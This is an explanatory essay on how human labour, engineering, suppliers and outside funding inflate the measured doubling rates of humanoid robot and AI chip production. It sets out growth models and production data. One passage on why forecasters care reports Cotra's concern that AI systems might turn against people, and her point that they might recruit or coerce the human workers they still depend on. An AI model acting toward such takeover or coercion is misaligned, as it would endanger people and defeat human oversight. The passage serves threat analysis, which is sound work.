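# How much human labour inflates measured doubling rates of AI and robot production

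## What a doubling time says, and where people come into it

An industry's doubling time is how long its yearly output, or the number of its machines in existence, takes to double. Forecasters watch the doubling times of robots and AI chips because machines that could build more machines without human help might multiply much faster than today's economy grows. Humanoid robots are the most striking case so far. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated that the world made about 16,000 of them in 2025 and that yearly production was doubling every six months. The pace held into 2026, when The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* (2026) reported that over 22,000 were shipped in the first half of the year, nearly 300 per cent more than a year earlier, or almost two doublings in twelve months.

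Hardly any of these robots helped to make other robots. People designed and assembled them, and ran the plants that supplied their motors. The exceptions are recent and partial. At a factory that the Chinese maker UBTech opened in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026, the company's own robots unstack, load and carry parts alongside human staff (Gasgoo, *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes*, 2026). For final assembly, the plant uses robotic arms, power-assisted lifting gear and rotating worktables (Kanchwala, *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, 2026). The six-month doubling time therefore describes an industry that depends on human labour. We can't work out from the production figures how fast robots could make robots without people.

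### Rates, stocks and flows

A doubling time is a growth rate in another form. If a quantity grows continuously at a rate g per year, then after t years it stands at e^(gt) times its starting value. It has doubled when e^(gT) = 2, so the doubling time is

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g.

A doubling every six months means a g of about 1.39 per year. News reports usually give the increase over a year instead, which at this rate is 300 per cent, because the quantity quadruples. Putting 3.00 into the formula in place of 1.39 would give a doubling time of under three months, less than half the true one. The correct g is ln(1 + r), where r is the yearly increase as a fraction. For an economy growing at 3 per cent a year, the mistake would hardly matter, because r and g are nearly equal at low rates.

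The doubling time is inversely proportional to the growth rate g, so anything that inflates g shortens the doubling time. If half of a measured g came from sources that would disappear if people withdrew, the doubling time without those sources would be twice the measured one. If nine tenths did, it would be ten times as long.

It also matters whether the quantity that doubles is a stock, the number of machines in existence, or a flow, the number made per year. Denain and Rivière's six-month figure refers to the flow, whereas *The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) defines the robot doubling time as the time it takes to double the number of robots in the world, which is a stock. The two can grow at very different rates. If a country has 1,000 machines and makes 10 this year, 20 the next and 40 the year after, its flow doubles annually but its stock grows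 by only 7 per cent over the three years. If a country starts with no machines and makes 100 every year, its flow doesn't grow at all, but its stock doubles between the end of the first year and the end of the second, and again by the end of the fourth.

Stock and flow double in the same time only when the flow has grown at a steady rate for some time, because nearly everything in existence then dates from the last few doublings. Humanoids are close to that condition. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 in total by September 2026 and shipped 9,700 in the first half of that year, by the company's figures in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

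In a system of machines that make machines, the existing stock produces the flow of new ones. So far, humanoids contribute very little to making more humanoids. The flow depends on how many people and factories are working on humanoids, and it would be much the same if every humanoid already sold sat unused.

Growth also looks faster when it starts from a small base. Going from 500 robots a year to 1,000 takes 500 more robots, which one modest workshop could supply, while going from 500,000 to a million takes a thousand times as many. Denain and Rivière therefore write of "a tiny, anomalous base" and put more trust in the trends for established kinds of robot. The Liuzhou plant, which covers 14,000 square metres, has a planned capacity of 10,000 robots a year, equal to more than 60 per cent of world output in 2025. A single building can therefore supply most of a doubling at this stage, but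 not once output runs to millions.

### Where people enter the figures

Outside support means everything a robot or chip industry receives from people and from the rest of the economy: labour, engineering, parts, buildings and money. The most visible part is the work of people who assemble, test and repair the machines. According to Denain and Rivière, the American firm Agility plans to employ 500 people at its humanoid factory. Repair is easier to overlook because it continues for as long as the machine is in use. Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed about it in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate about how soon AI systems could sustain themselves. Lee imagined a robot that has to return to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn down. Production statistics include that robot as one unit, like any other, but leave out the people who keep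 it running.

Engineers come in earlier, before production starts. AgiBot told Global Times that building a prototype in a laboratory, designing a product fit for mass production, and setting up supply chains, quality control and maintenance are "entirely separate challenges". At Liuzhou, UBTech and Siemens built a digital replica of the workshop to test the production process on a computer. In chip plants, particular employees hold much of the engineering knowledge. Lee points to thousands of people in Taiwan who know which settings a given machine needs and what goes wrong otherwise. He thinks that without them, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with all the textbooks.

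Assembly hours rise with the number of robots, while engineering hours need not, because one design serves every copy. But engineers also make each generation cheaper or better than the last, which attracts new buyers. These improvements may account for much of a fast doubling time, and they would stop if the engineers left, even if the existing production lines somehow kept running.

Robot production also depends on workers at suppliers. A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers, gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one, along with motors, screws, sensors and batteries. The people who make these parts mostly work for other firms, which in turn rely on miners, smelters and lorry drivers. Lee argues that people are hard to remove from this long chain even where machines do 99 per cent of a job, because somebody has to be there for the last 1 per cent.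 If the industry needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR and is much more optimistic than Lee about automation, would like to see a detailed map of the whole chain, with a count of the people it needs and how that count changes.

People also build the factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that building one of Tesla's largest plants takes about 2,000 workers. As a model of what is possible in China, they use Tesla's Shanghai factory, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. A young industry can avoid much of this work by using existing buildings. Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, and a robot maker could convert a car plant too. The people who built that plant years earlier would then be contributing to robot output, but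 no current account of the robot industry would include their work.

Finally, somebody has to want the robots and pay for them. In April 2026 Denain and Rivière judged that most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because the machines could do little useful work. Unlike a tractor, which earns back its price through farm work, a humanoid on a trade-fair stand has to be paid for with money that people earned elsewhere, so the industry's growth depends on how much of that money keeps coming. Arms production in the Second World War, one of Denain and Rivière's comparisons, grew enormously for years and dropped sharply as soon as demand disappeared. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* includes this kind of support in a simple model, where a machine sector reinvests its own output and also receives a share of national income from the existing economy.

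### Three growth rates

Considering outside support lets us distinguish three growth rates that are easily confused in discussions of robot production. The measured rate is the growth rate in production statistics, with all outside support included.

The self-reproduction rate of today's machines, meaning the fastest they could grow by reinvesting only their own output without human help, is near zero. Cotra wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that removing people would cut output by 100 per cent in every major sector of the economy, and that this has always been so. If nobody could do any farm work, the ploughs and combine harvesters "would just sit there". Strictly speaking, the rate is slightly below zero, because idle machines rust and nobody would replace them. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines in a sector could first produce anything unaided, however inefficiently.

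People and machines make each other productive, so subtracting one rate from the other doesn't show that people are responsible for all the measured growth. In Cotra's farming example, taking away the tractors and weeders instead of the people would probably cut yields by well over 90 per cent. The losses from removing each in turn add up to far more than 100 per cent, so no fixed share of the measured rate belongs to human labour. A rate near zero today also doesn't show how productive the same machines would be if robots and computers took over the human part of the work.

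An automated system is a set of mines, power plants, factories, robots and computers that makes more of itself without human work. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* defines the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, as the fastest a whole economy of this kind could grow if all its output went back into production. No such system exists, so researchers can't measure this rate and have to calculate it from assumptions about what the machines could do and what they would cost.

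The system has to be large. Davidson and Hadshar stress that individual robots probably could not copy themselves; a whole array of factories would do it together, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. A robot that could assemble a copy of itself from a kit would still depend on the outside world for everything in the kit. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra lists what AI systems would need to do to keep copying themselves on hardware like today's: mine quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips, put up buildings to house the chips, generate the power, and repair all of it as it wears out.

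### Help for the part, shortage for the whole

Human involvement raises the measured growth of today's robot industry in some ways and lowers it in others, so an automated system working without human help might grow either more slowly or faster than the industry does now.

Outside support raises the measured growth rate of a small industry, because the industry can draw on an economy many times its size. For example, a robot industry that employs one worker in 10,000 and needs the same amount of labour for every robot could double its output ten times and still employ only about one worker in ten. After three more doublings it would need about four workers in five, and there would be too few workers for another. At six months per doubling, it would reach that point in six and a half years, and for most of that time its growth would show no sign of a limit. In practice, each robot would take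 less labour as the makers gained experience, which would delay the limit. Rising wages would make it arrive sooner, since the industry would be competing for staff with hospitals and farms long before the last doubling.

The economy as a whole has no larger economy to draw on, so a scarcity of workers lowers its growth rate. As Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, "You cannot manufacture new workers." Building many more factories today would be of little use because nobody could staff them, so people consume most of what the economy produces and reinvest only a small part in new capacity. An automated system could manufacture its workers along with everything else. A forecast that extends the humanoid trend therefore relies on help from the rest of the economy, which cannot grow at the same pace forever. Extending the growth of the whole economy instead assumes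 a continuing labour shortage, which full automation would remove.

Researchers disagree about how much of the shortage partial automation would remove. The economists Jones and Tonetti find that even when rapidly improving machines do most tasks, the tasks left to slowly improving human labour constrain output. Binder accepts that some tasks may resist automation but thinks they matter less than they seem to, because workers freed from the other tasks can move to the ones that remain. If people still had to handle one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. The two positions are fairly close, because the remaining task would still limit growth, though only after a large increase. Binder expects someone to automate that task before production reaches the limit. Lee, with the 1 per cent of the job at the Chilean mine in mind, expects people and robots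 to need each other for a long time.

### Why forecasters want the answer

Davidson and Hadshar use the term industrial explosion for a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. The researcher Carl Shulman described the same loop in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He said automation would remove "the human bottleneck on the expansion of physical industry", and the stock of machines could then grow with a regular doubling time. Binder uses official records of what industries buy from one another to work out how short that doubling time could be. Cotra instead asks when AI systems could keep multiplying if every human died.

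Much of the interest in doubling times concerns the balance of power between states. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. With a doubling time of ten years, the same head start would mean about 15 per cent more. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill ask whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and why the industrial explosion gets about 1 per cent of the attention that goes to runaway improvement in AI software.

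Cotra is concerned about AI systems that might turn against people. Systems that wiped out humanity before they could run their own mines, power plants and chip factories "would be taking themselves down with us". That dependence gives people some protection while it lasts, though AI systems might take control without killing everyone and continue to rely on human workers. Cotra therefore wants to know how many people the machines still need, as well as when that number reaches zero. An AI population that needed a million people would be in a very different position from one that needed a thousand, because it might be able to recruit or coerce a thousand.

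## Theory: separating self-reproduction from outside support

Suppose that a stock of K machines grows in two ways. The machines make more machines, which raises the stock at the self-reproduction rate λ (the Greek letter lambda), after allowing for wear. Outside support adds the equivalent of another I machines a year. The yearly increase is then

dK/dt = λK + I,

and dividing by K gives the growth rate that an observer would measure:

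g = λ + I/K.

A fixed amount of help matters a great deal to a small stock and very little to a large one. Take a λ of 0.6 per year and outside support of 10 machines a year:

| Machines in existence | Growth from the machines themselves, per year | Growth from outside support, per year | Measured growth rate, per year | Momentary doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3 months |
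| 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 8 months |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 12 months |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 14 months |

The momentary doubling time is 0.693/g, the time the stock would take to double if the growth rate stayed constant. Because the rate keeps falling, the step from 5 machines to 10 takes about four months instead of three. The stock reaches 100 after 2.8 years, by which time a forecaster who had extended the first doubling time would have expected about 7,400 machines. The doubling time lengthens from 3 months to 12 even though the machines reproduce exactly as well at the end as at the start, so an observer might wrongly suspect a problem with the technology.

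In the example, percentage growth is highest at the start, when the fewest machines are added. The stock grows by 13 machines a year then, and by 70 a year when it reaches 100. This may be why people can describe the same early period as either explosive or slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts a fairly gradual start to the industrial explosion, because people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots.

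### Support that grows

Support for a booming industry seldom stays constant. If I grows at a steady rate h that is lower than λ, the machines' own contribution eventually dominates and the measured rate approaches λ. If h is higher than λ, the stock can never outgrow its support. The ratio I/K settles at h − λ, and the measured growth rate becomes

g = λ + (h − λ) = h.

λ has dropped out. The growth rate now depends only on how fast the outside world increases its help, and it would be the same for good machines and for useless ones. The share of growth that comes from inside is λ/h, which nobody can work out from g alone.

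At the humanoid industry's pace of one doubling every six months, h would be 1.39 per year. The machines would account for 43 per cent of the growth if λ were 0.6, 7 per cent if it were 0.1, and none if it were zero. All three cases produce the same curve, so a steady exponential does not prove self-reproduction. Office chairs, which cannot make more chairs, would also double in number every six months if companies doubled their spending on them every six months.

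When the support stops, growth in each of the three cases drops at once from h to λ, and the yearly addition to the stock drops to λ/h of its former level. With a λ of 0.6, the doubling time goes from 6 months to 14. With a λ of 0.1, it goes to seven years, and with a λ of zero, the stock stops growing. If the support continues but stops increasing, growth slows more gradually. With a λ of 0.6, the measured rate would fall from 1.39 to about 0.87 over the first year and continue towards 0.6.

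### Binder's one-sector model

Binder has used the same equation to estimate how quickly an automated sector could overtake the existing economy. Investors put a fixed fraction f of GDP each year into fully automated factories. The new sector starts with nothing and reinvests everything it makes, while the old economy stays the same size. Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old one. If each dollar of yearly output requires v dollars of capital, this takes

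T = (1/λ) ln(1 + λv/f) years.

About 13 per cent of American GDP goes into physical capital such as buildings, equipment and housing, and Binder treats this as a rough upper limit for f. Investing that much would double total output in about five years, while investing 0.1 per cent would still double it in about twelve.

A λ of about 0.6 per year fits both results. If v is 3, roughly the American ratio of capital to output, this gives 4.5 and 12.5 years. A λ of 0.5 gives 5.1 and 14.6 years, and a λ of 0.7 gives 4.1 and 10.9 years, so neither fits as well. The estimate of 0.6 also agrees with the 0.56 to 0.61 per year that *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates from American industry data for machines run as intensively as they are now.

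The size of the investment matters so little because the sector can make up for an investment 130 times smaller with about seven more doublings, at 14 months each. The investment's size doesn't affect the measured growth rate, because a sector that began with nothing has built up capital in proportion to what it received, so I/K depends only on λ and the sector's age. Its capital would be doubling in about six months after one year, and in nearly twelve after three years, whether it received 13 per cent of GDP or 0.1 per cent. A one-year-old automated sector with a λ of 0.6 would show about the same doubling time as today's humanoid production, where λ is close to zero.

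The model assumes that today's economy can supply whatever the new sector needs, an assumption that Binder's many-sector simulation drops. It also assumes that the owners of the automated factories reinvest all the profits. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes technological self-replication, where machines can make machines, from financial self-sustenance, where the income from machines yields enough saving to pay for further automation. A robot factory that could copy itself in a year will not do so if its owners spend the profits on consumption. λ is the fastest growth rate the machines allow, and actual growth without outside money may be well below it.

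### When machines need workers

So far, outside support has only added machines to the stock, and the machines have worked without it. Money and parts fit this description, but operators do not, because most machines produce nothing when nobody runs them. The simplest way to represent this is a production function with fixed proportions:

Y = min(K/v, L/n).

Here Y is yearly output, L is the number of workers, and each unit of output takes v machines and n workers. Output is the smaller of what the machines can support and what the workers can support. If a workshop has 100 sewing machines and 100 tailors, and each machine needs one tailor, another 100 machines would sit idle and the workshop would make no more shirts.

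A small industry can hire workers from the rest of the economy, so its output follows K/v and grows as fast as its stock of machines. An economy that already employs all its workers produces L/n, which increases only if the workforce grows or n, the labour needed per unit of output, falls. If the workforce is constant and n falls by 2 per cent a year, output grows by 2 per cent a year however much people save. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) puts the growth of labour-augmenting technology, which has the same effect as adding workers, at a similar rate, about 2 per cent a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution.

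According to Binder, Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce because they have so little to gain from extra machines. We therefore can't infer λ from the growth rate of the whole economy any more than from the growth rate of humanoid production. The economy's growth rate reflects how fast people become more productive, and λ could be ten or twenty times higher than that without showing up in the national statistics.

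The limit disappears if the economy can manufacture workers. Let c be the cost of a robot that does one worker's job, with robots and other machines both measured by the output it takes to make them. An extra unit of yearly output then requires an investment of v for the machines and nc for the robots that run them. If all output goes into expansion, the growth rate before wear is

1/(v + nc).

The number of human workers no longer appears in the formula. If v is 1.5 and nc is 0.1, output grows at 0.63 per year, slightly below the 0.67 it would reach if labour cost nothing. If robots were ten times as expensive, output would grow at 0.4 per year, still about twenty times the rate of the economy whose growth depends on people becoming more productive. As Binder points out, an economy that can build more workers doesn't need new ideas to grow.

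### Growth theory with manufactured labour

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (2001) adds manufactured labour to a standard growth model. Total labour is L = H + U, where H is work by people and U is work by machines intelligent enough to replace them. While computers are expensive, nobody buys such machines, so U is zero. Once computers are cheap enough, firms can expand the supply of labour as fast as they want. With parameter values that Hanson considers conservative, the growth rate rises from 0.043 to 0.45 per year and the doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. If people kept a 5 per cent share of output in jobs that only humans can do, for instance because customers value human service, the doubling time would be 27 months.

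Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years for reasons outside the model, and that doubling all the inputs less than doubles output. If computer prices stay constant, the same formula gives a growth rate of 0.043 per year with machine intelligence, which is the economy's starting rate. The acceleration therefore depends on somebody continually making computers cheaper, so the 18 months is not the time in which machines could reproduce themselves. If human engineers are the ones lowering the prices, most of the growth in this supposedly automated economy relies on outside support.

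Trammell and Korinek isolate the machines' own contribution more cleanly. In their simplest case, machines and people are perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL.

A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and BL is what people produce on their own. If society invests a fraction s of all output and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, then

dK/dt = (sA − d)K + sBL.

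This has the same form as dK/dt = λK + I. When s is 1, the first bracket is λ, and the savings from human work take the place of outside support. With L fixed and B growing slowly, people's contribution becomes negligible as machines multiply, and output grows exponentially even if A never improves. If A improves, growth accelerates, and the robots might double in number one year and triple the next.

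This only requires machines to replace labour in making other machines. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where capital multiplies rapidly even though consumer services still depend on people. Binder similarly points out that babysitters do not affect how fast steelworks and robot factories can expand.

Robots can also become worth building without improving. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, ordinary growth raises wages until a robot can do a job for less than a worker. If equipment earns a third of national income, firms start building robots when the equipment per worker is worth more than half the price of a robot. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $420,000 per worker. If all of that counts as equipment, a robot that could do everything a worker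 does would be worth building at any price below about $850,000, but nobody sells one today.

Erdil and Besiroglu themselves ask how cheap an AI worker would have to be for the economy to grow by more than 30 per cent a year without any technological progress. Investors in their model divide savings between ordinary capital and AI workers. Growth passes the threshold if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000,

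where c is the cost of the computing that replaces one worker and s is the fraction of output invested. Their own estimate of c was $15,000, based on 2023 hardware and on a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second. An investment rate of 20 per cent would then be enough, and delays of a few years between spending and results would lower growth only slightly. But if the brain performs ten times as many operations, c becomes $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The estimate also leaves out robot bodies, which makes it a better guide to office work than to factories.

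### Arguments about substitution

The main objection to these models is that machines have historically been poor substitutes for people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of capital to labour changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. It is zero if the two must be used in fixed proportions and infinite if they are perfect substitutes. Accumulating machines is usually enough to drive rapid growth only if the elasticity is above one. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States.

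Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, take the objection furthest. In their model, the tasks left to people are weak links, so total output stays finite even if output in all the other tasks is infinite. Their simulation, calibrated to the American economy, shows growth accelerating, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been otherwise, and only 19 per cent higher by 2060. They obtained the share of automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, and they warn that their numbers will probably change.

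Jones and Tonetti's historical results can also support the other side. In a later version of the paper, they calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Better machines for the old tasks contributed little. Machines could not do most human work in those decades, so we can't use an elasticity measured then to determine what would happen if they could. Jones and Tonetti themselves treat capital and labour as perfect substitutes within any single task.

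*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) builds a model on this distinction. Capital and labour may be complements at any given level of automation, but firms accumulate data and capital, which extends the range of tasks that machines can do. Labour becomes almost unnecessary and output grows without bound in finite time, even though the elasticity estimated at any one moment might be below one. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly tasks pass from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti simulate one future in which machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite, and another in which a few tasks always need people and growth falls back to the rate at which humans improve. The two futures look very similar for the first 75 years.

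Workers also need time to move to the tasks that remain. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* describes a growth model whose default settings give 23 per cent growth in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely. Its researchers added optional frictions, including obstacles to moving labour between jobs and investors' doubts about how far automation will go. Such frictions can delay rapid growth for years, but they have little effect on λ, which describes a system that no longer employs people.

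The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* makes a different criticism, about returns to scale. It argues that explosive growth in models like Erdil and Besiroglu's follows trivially from the knife-edge assumption that output increases at least in proportion to capital. If output increases even slightly less, each new machine adds less than the one before, and growth eventually dies away.

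This is correct about the very long run, but growth can take a long time to slow substantially. Suppose land and minerals accounted for 5 per cent of production, so that doubling the machines raised output by 93.2 per cent instead of 100. After ten doublings there would be about a thousand times as many machines, and their growth rate before subtracting wear would still be 71 per cent of its original value. Trammell and Korinek put the actual share of natural resources below 5 per cent. The objection would be much stronger if some scarce input were essential and irreplaceable, because its share would then rise as everything else became plentiful.

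### What data would identify λ

Production records can supply g and K, but the equation g = λ + I/K still has two unknowns, λ and I. If outside support stayed constant while the stock grew, two observations would be enough to find both. In the example at the start, the measured rate was 2.6 per year with 5 machines and 0.7 with 100, so λ must be 0.6 per year and support 10 machines a year. The method fails if support has grown along with the stock, as it has in the humanoid industry, because I/K then hardly changes and looks like part of λ.

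An interruption in outside support would be more informative. If a funding collapse or an export ban cut off that support for reasons unrelated to the machines, any growth that continued would come from the machines themselves. The interruption would have to last longer than the stored parts, and it would have to remove the human workers as well as the money, because a robot factory that loses its investors but keeps its staff still has outside support.

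Researchers could also try to measure I directly, by adding up everything an industry receives from elsewhere and converting it into machines per year. They would need to know how much labour goes into a machine, including suppliers' work, and have a way of counting engineers whose designs serve every copy. They would also have to separate help that adds machines from work that keeps existing machines running. If removing people lowers λ, subtracting I/K from the measured rate overestimates the growth rate without people.

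All these methods apply to existing machines. For an automated system, researchers can calculate the von Neumann growth rate without any growth statistics if they know what each industry uses up per unit of output, how much equipment it needs and how fast that equipment wears out. Input-output tables and capital accounts contain most of these figures, but for human work the tables record only wages. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore has to assume how many robots and how much computing would replace each industry's workers.

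## Production records: how fast robots and AI chips are growing

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of five kinds the world made in 2025, and how quickly yearly output of each kind was doubling, based on the trend from 2022 to 2025. The last column of the table shows their doubling times as growth per year.

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
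| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 29% |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 22% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 9% |

Robotic arms are at the bottom of the table, although they already help to manufacture other robots. If self-reproduction were driving the growth of robot production, they should be near the top. Wheeled robots, which are mostly vacuum cleaners, manufacture nothing, yet production of robotic lawn mowers, a small part of that category, is growing by over 300 per cent a year, as fast as production of humanoids.

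Humanoid shipments stayed on trend in the first half of 2026, but the trend is a poor guide to the future. The numbers are small, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Extending the trend to 2031 also gives about 75 million humanoids, three times the number of quadrupeds, even though quadrupeds already have paying uses in inspection and security. Production would pass 500,000 a year in early 2028, which is the most that the current world supply of precision gears could support. In Denain and Rivière's own scenario, the doubling time lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027. But they don't dismiss the trend altogether, because humanoid production is growing faster than that of many products at a comparable stage. Manufacturers have also hardly begun to invest in automated production lines, since sales have been too small to justify them.

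Quadrupeds are a better guide. Their output has grown from a few thousand a year to 81,000, and Chinese makers have cut prices to more than 90 per cent below those of the American pioneer Boston Dynamics. The cheapest models now cost about $1,600. Some of the growth must be a response to those prices, so the ten-month doubling time partly reflects how fast prices have fallen.

The doubling time for robotic arms is long and uncertain. Growth of 9 per cent a year adds up to only 29 per cent over three years. If output in 2025 had been a tenth lower, the calculated doubling time would have been about 14 years instead of eight. An equal error for humanoids would have changed their doubling time from six months to 6.2 months. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, found no growth over a slightly earlier period. It counted 553,000 new industrial robots in 2022, 541,000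 in 2023 and 542,000 in 2024.

### The stock of robots

The number of industrial robots in use kept rising while installations stayed flat, because factories installed far more robots than they retired. The federation put the number at 4.66 million in 2024, 9 per cent more than the year before. At that rate it would double in eight years. According to Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought, the last doubling of the world's robots took six years, which is growth of about 12 per cent a year.

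If installations stayed at 542,000 a year, the stock of industrial robots would soon stop growing. The federation assumes that a robot works for twelve years, so the stock could reach at most about 6.5 million and would never double again.

Humanoids are at the other extreme, because nearly all of them were built so recently that their stock doubles about as fast as their output. But the 16,000 made in 2025 equalled only about 0.3 per cent of the industrial robots already at work. The doubling time for robots can therefore be six months or eight years, depending on whether we count humanoids or industrial robots.

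### Computing power sold

Epoch AI, the research group that also published Denain and Rivière's estimates, measures computing power in H100-equivalents instead of counting AI chips, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an H100, the Nvidia chip that companies used most widely in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

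Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold, doubling every four and a half months. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the change statistically significant. Any slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next chip, Rubin, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July.

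These figures refer to the flow of new computing power. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, over a period that includes the surge of 2023. In 2025 alone, according to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled, while newly installed computing power was 2.7 times that of 2024. If both figures are right, the additions in 2025 were twice the stock at the end of 2024, and chips added in 2024 made up about three quarters of that stock. Because so much of the stock was new, it could grow faster than the flow for a while.

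Chip makers don't publish complete sales figures, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* infers most of them from revenue, prices and press reports. Most of its estimates for particular chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It counts chips once the maker has delivered them, which can be some time before a data centre switches them on. It doesn't subtract retired chips, but this matters little while the stock is so new.

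Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of useful work. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. For the same chips, the doubling time was a little over five months measured by capacity to run agents and nearly nine months measured by computing power.

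### Better chips and more money

The computing power companies buy equals their spending multiplied by the computing power they get per dollar, so the growth factors of the two also multiply. Davidson and Hadshar assumed in 2025 that computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, or grows 1.41-fold a year. For total computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending would then have to grow about 1.8-fold a year (2.5/1.41).

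Epoch AI has since measured faster improvement. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 per cent more performance each year, after adjusting for inflation. Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power sold by 1.49 gives spending growth of about 1.7-fold a year. The statistical uncertainty in the 49 per cent, from 36 to 66, puts spending growth between 1.5-fold and 1.8-fold. If spending had stayed constant, the computing power sold would have doubled every 21 months. If chips had stopped improving and spending had still grown 1.7-fold a year, it would have doubled every 16 months. With both kinds of growth, it doubles every nine months.

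A three-year average does not show that the source of the growth changed. Epoch AI's quarterly spending estimates add up to about $39 billion for 2023, $120 billion for 2024 and $196 billion for 2025, in 2025 dollars.

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending | 3.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Growth in performance per dollar | 1.23-fold | 1.91-fold |
| Growth in performance bought | 3.8-fold | 3.1-fold |

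In 2024 nearly all the growth came from buyers spending more on chips much like those of the year before. In 2025 more than half came from better value, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100. The 3.1-fold growth for 2025 is higher than the 2.7-fold growth in installed computing power, partly because the two series measure performance differently and cover slightly different sets of chips. The surge in spending also appears in Epoch AI's summary of Nvidia's accounts, where revenue from computing products rose from $38.9 billion in the fiscal year to January 2024 to $102.3 billion in the next, and then to $111 billion in the nine months after that.

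The split between more chips and more powerful chips can change just as abruptly within a single product line. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Venkat Somala and Josh You, 2026) found that shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65 per cent in one quarter, to roughly 800,000, while their total computing power doubled. The average chip was about a fifth more powerful, so most of the doubling came from making more chips.

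Performance per dollar depends on prices as well as engineering. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI uses the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin, but for Google's it uses what Google pays its suppliers. If Nvidia accepted a smaller margin, performance per dollar would rise without any improvement in the chips or the factories. Spending figures also depend on margins, since a rise in spending can mean more silicon or a higher profit on the same silicon. Looking at what goes into a chip helps show how much more the factories are making.

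### New factories and borrowed capacity

An AI chip consists mainly of a logic die, which does the computing, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data. Advanced packaging joins them on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic and packages the chips, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025.

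That is 2.4 times as much, in a year when buyers' spending on finished chips grew only 1.6-fold. Higher memory prices may explain some of the difference, but packaging capacity, which can be measured in wafers rather than money, grew by a similar amount. Epoch AI puts TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. If capacity rose steadily between those dates, the plants could package slightly more than twice as many wafers in 2025 as in 2024.

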